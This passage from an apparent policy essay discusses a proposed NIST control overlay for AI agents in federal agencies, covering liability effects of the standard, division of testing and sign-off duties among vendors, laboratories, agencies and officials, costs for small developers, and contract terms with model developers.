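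A NIST standard would formally be voluntary outside the federal government, but Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that it would stay that way. They expect a published standard to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits and to be written into purchasing rules and insurers' criteria. Defence contracting already works this way. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI in the Defense Industrial Base*, contractors that adopt AI agents must still meet both SP 800-171 (NIST's requirements for controlled unclassified information) and the Pentagon's related certification scheme.

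Drafters should therefore write the clauses as if they were binding from the start. A single national number would be the riskiest part. A court might treat 1% as proof that a hospital took enough care when its patients needed far better protection, or as proof that a parks office was negligent. Numbers that each agency had explained would be harder to misapply. Under clause (f), a claimant's lawyer could also respond to a disclosure by producing the official's signed acceptance of 25 such events a year, and officials who foresee this may prefer to sign something vaguer. NIST can't remove that temptation, but under clause (f) the assessor would at least record a missing figure as a finding.

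### Who tests and who signs?

The vendor would test first, because it can fix the problems it finds. When a control is the only barrier, the vendor's results shouldn't be enough, and the overlay could require testing by an outside laboratory. NIST already relies on accredited laboratories to test entropy sources, but those laboratories follow a detailed procedure. NIST would need to write a procedure for agents and show that two laboratories testing the same product reach similar results. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, a presentation on the overlay project (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), lists guidelines that "can be consistently assessed" among the unmet needs.

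CAISI could help develop the procedure and hold the secret test cases. Pillitteri and Vassilev reported that CAISI had signed research and testing agreements with major AI developers, outside evaluators and universities, and had completed ten voluntary national security tests of models before their release. But the benefits agency needs a test of a whole system, including its instructions and permissions. CAISI is also too small a part of NIST to test every agency's agent.

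The work could be divided as follows:

| Who | What they do | What they sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Tests each version and reports every run | The claim, with its conditions |
| Accredited laboratory | Repeats the tests with secret cases and attacks the product | A test report for one version |
| Agency | Tests the configured system on its own letters | The security plan |
| Assessor | Compares the evidence with the completed clauses | The findings |
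| Authorizing official | Decides whether the expected harm is acceptable | The acceptance in clause (f) |

Only the authorizing official accepts the risk. If a laboratory's certificate replaced the official's decision, a product tested on a bank's letters could be used to answer crime victims.

Testing on this scale could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that only one respondent raised this point directly with NIST: ACT, a trade association for app developers, which warned against guidance that assumes every company has the capacity of a large cloud provider. The ordinary tests cost little, since a reviewer can check the results on 299 drafts in about 25 hours. But the 400-hour attack test would cost $60,000 if testers charge $150 an hour, and a small firm with one federal customer might not recover that.

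Agencies could spread that cost by sharing a laboratory's attack report, much as SP 800-53 lets one system inherit a "common control" that another organisation has implemented and assessed. Each agency would still need to run a short test on its own letters, because the miss rate depends on the mail. The overlay could also waive the outside attack test for low-impact systems that comply with clause (b). The park office would then need 11 drafts and a list of its controls, which even a very small supplier could manage.

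The agency can't complete the clauses without help from the developer of the underlying model, who is often not the vendor. Its contracts should secure:

- an identifier for each model version, notice before any change, and access to the old version during re-testing;
- results for each kind of harm, with the number of trials and the failed runs;
- reports of attack tests, including the effort involved and whether the developer trained the model on similar attacks;
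- prompt warning of any attack that the developer learns has succeeded;
- permission for the agency and its testers to attack the product, since a licence may forbid it.

Large developers may refuse some of these terms to a single agency, which is a reason for agencies to negotiate together. An agency that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep the tested version indefinitely, but it may find no developer willing to meet the other terms, and the agency or its vendor would have to do the testing. Where information is missing, the assessor should record "other than satisfied". The authorizing official may still approve the agent, but would have to state in clause (f) that its failure rate is unknown.
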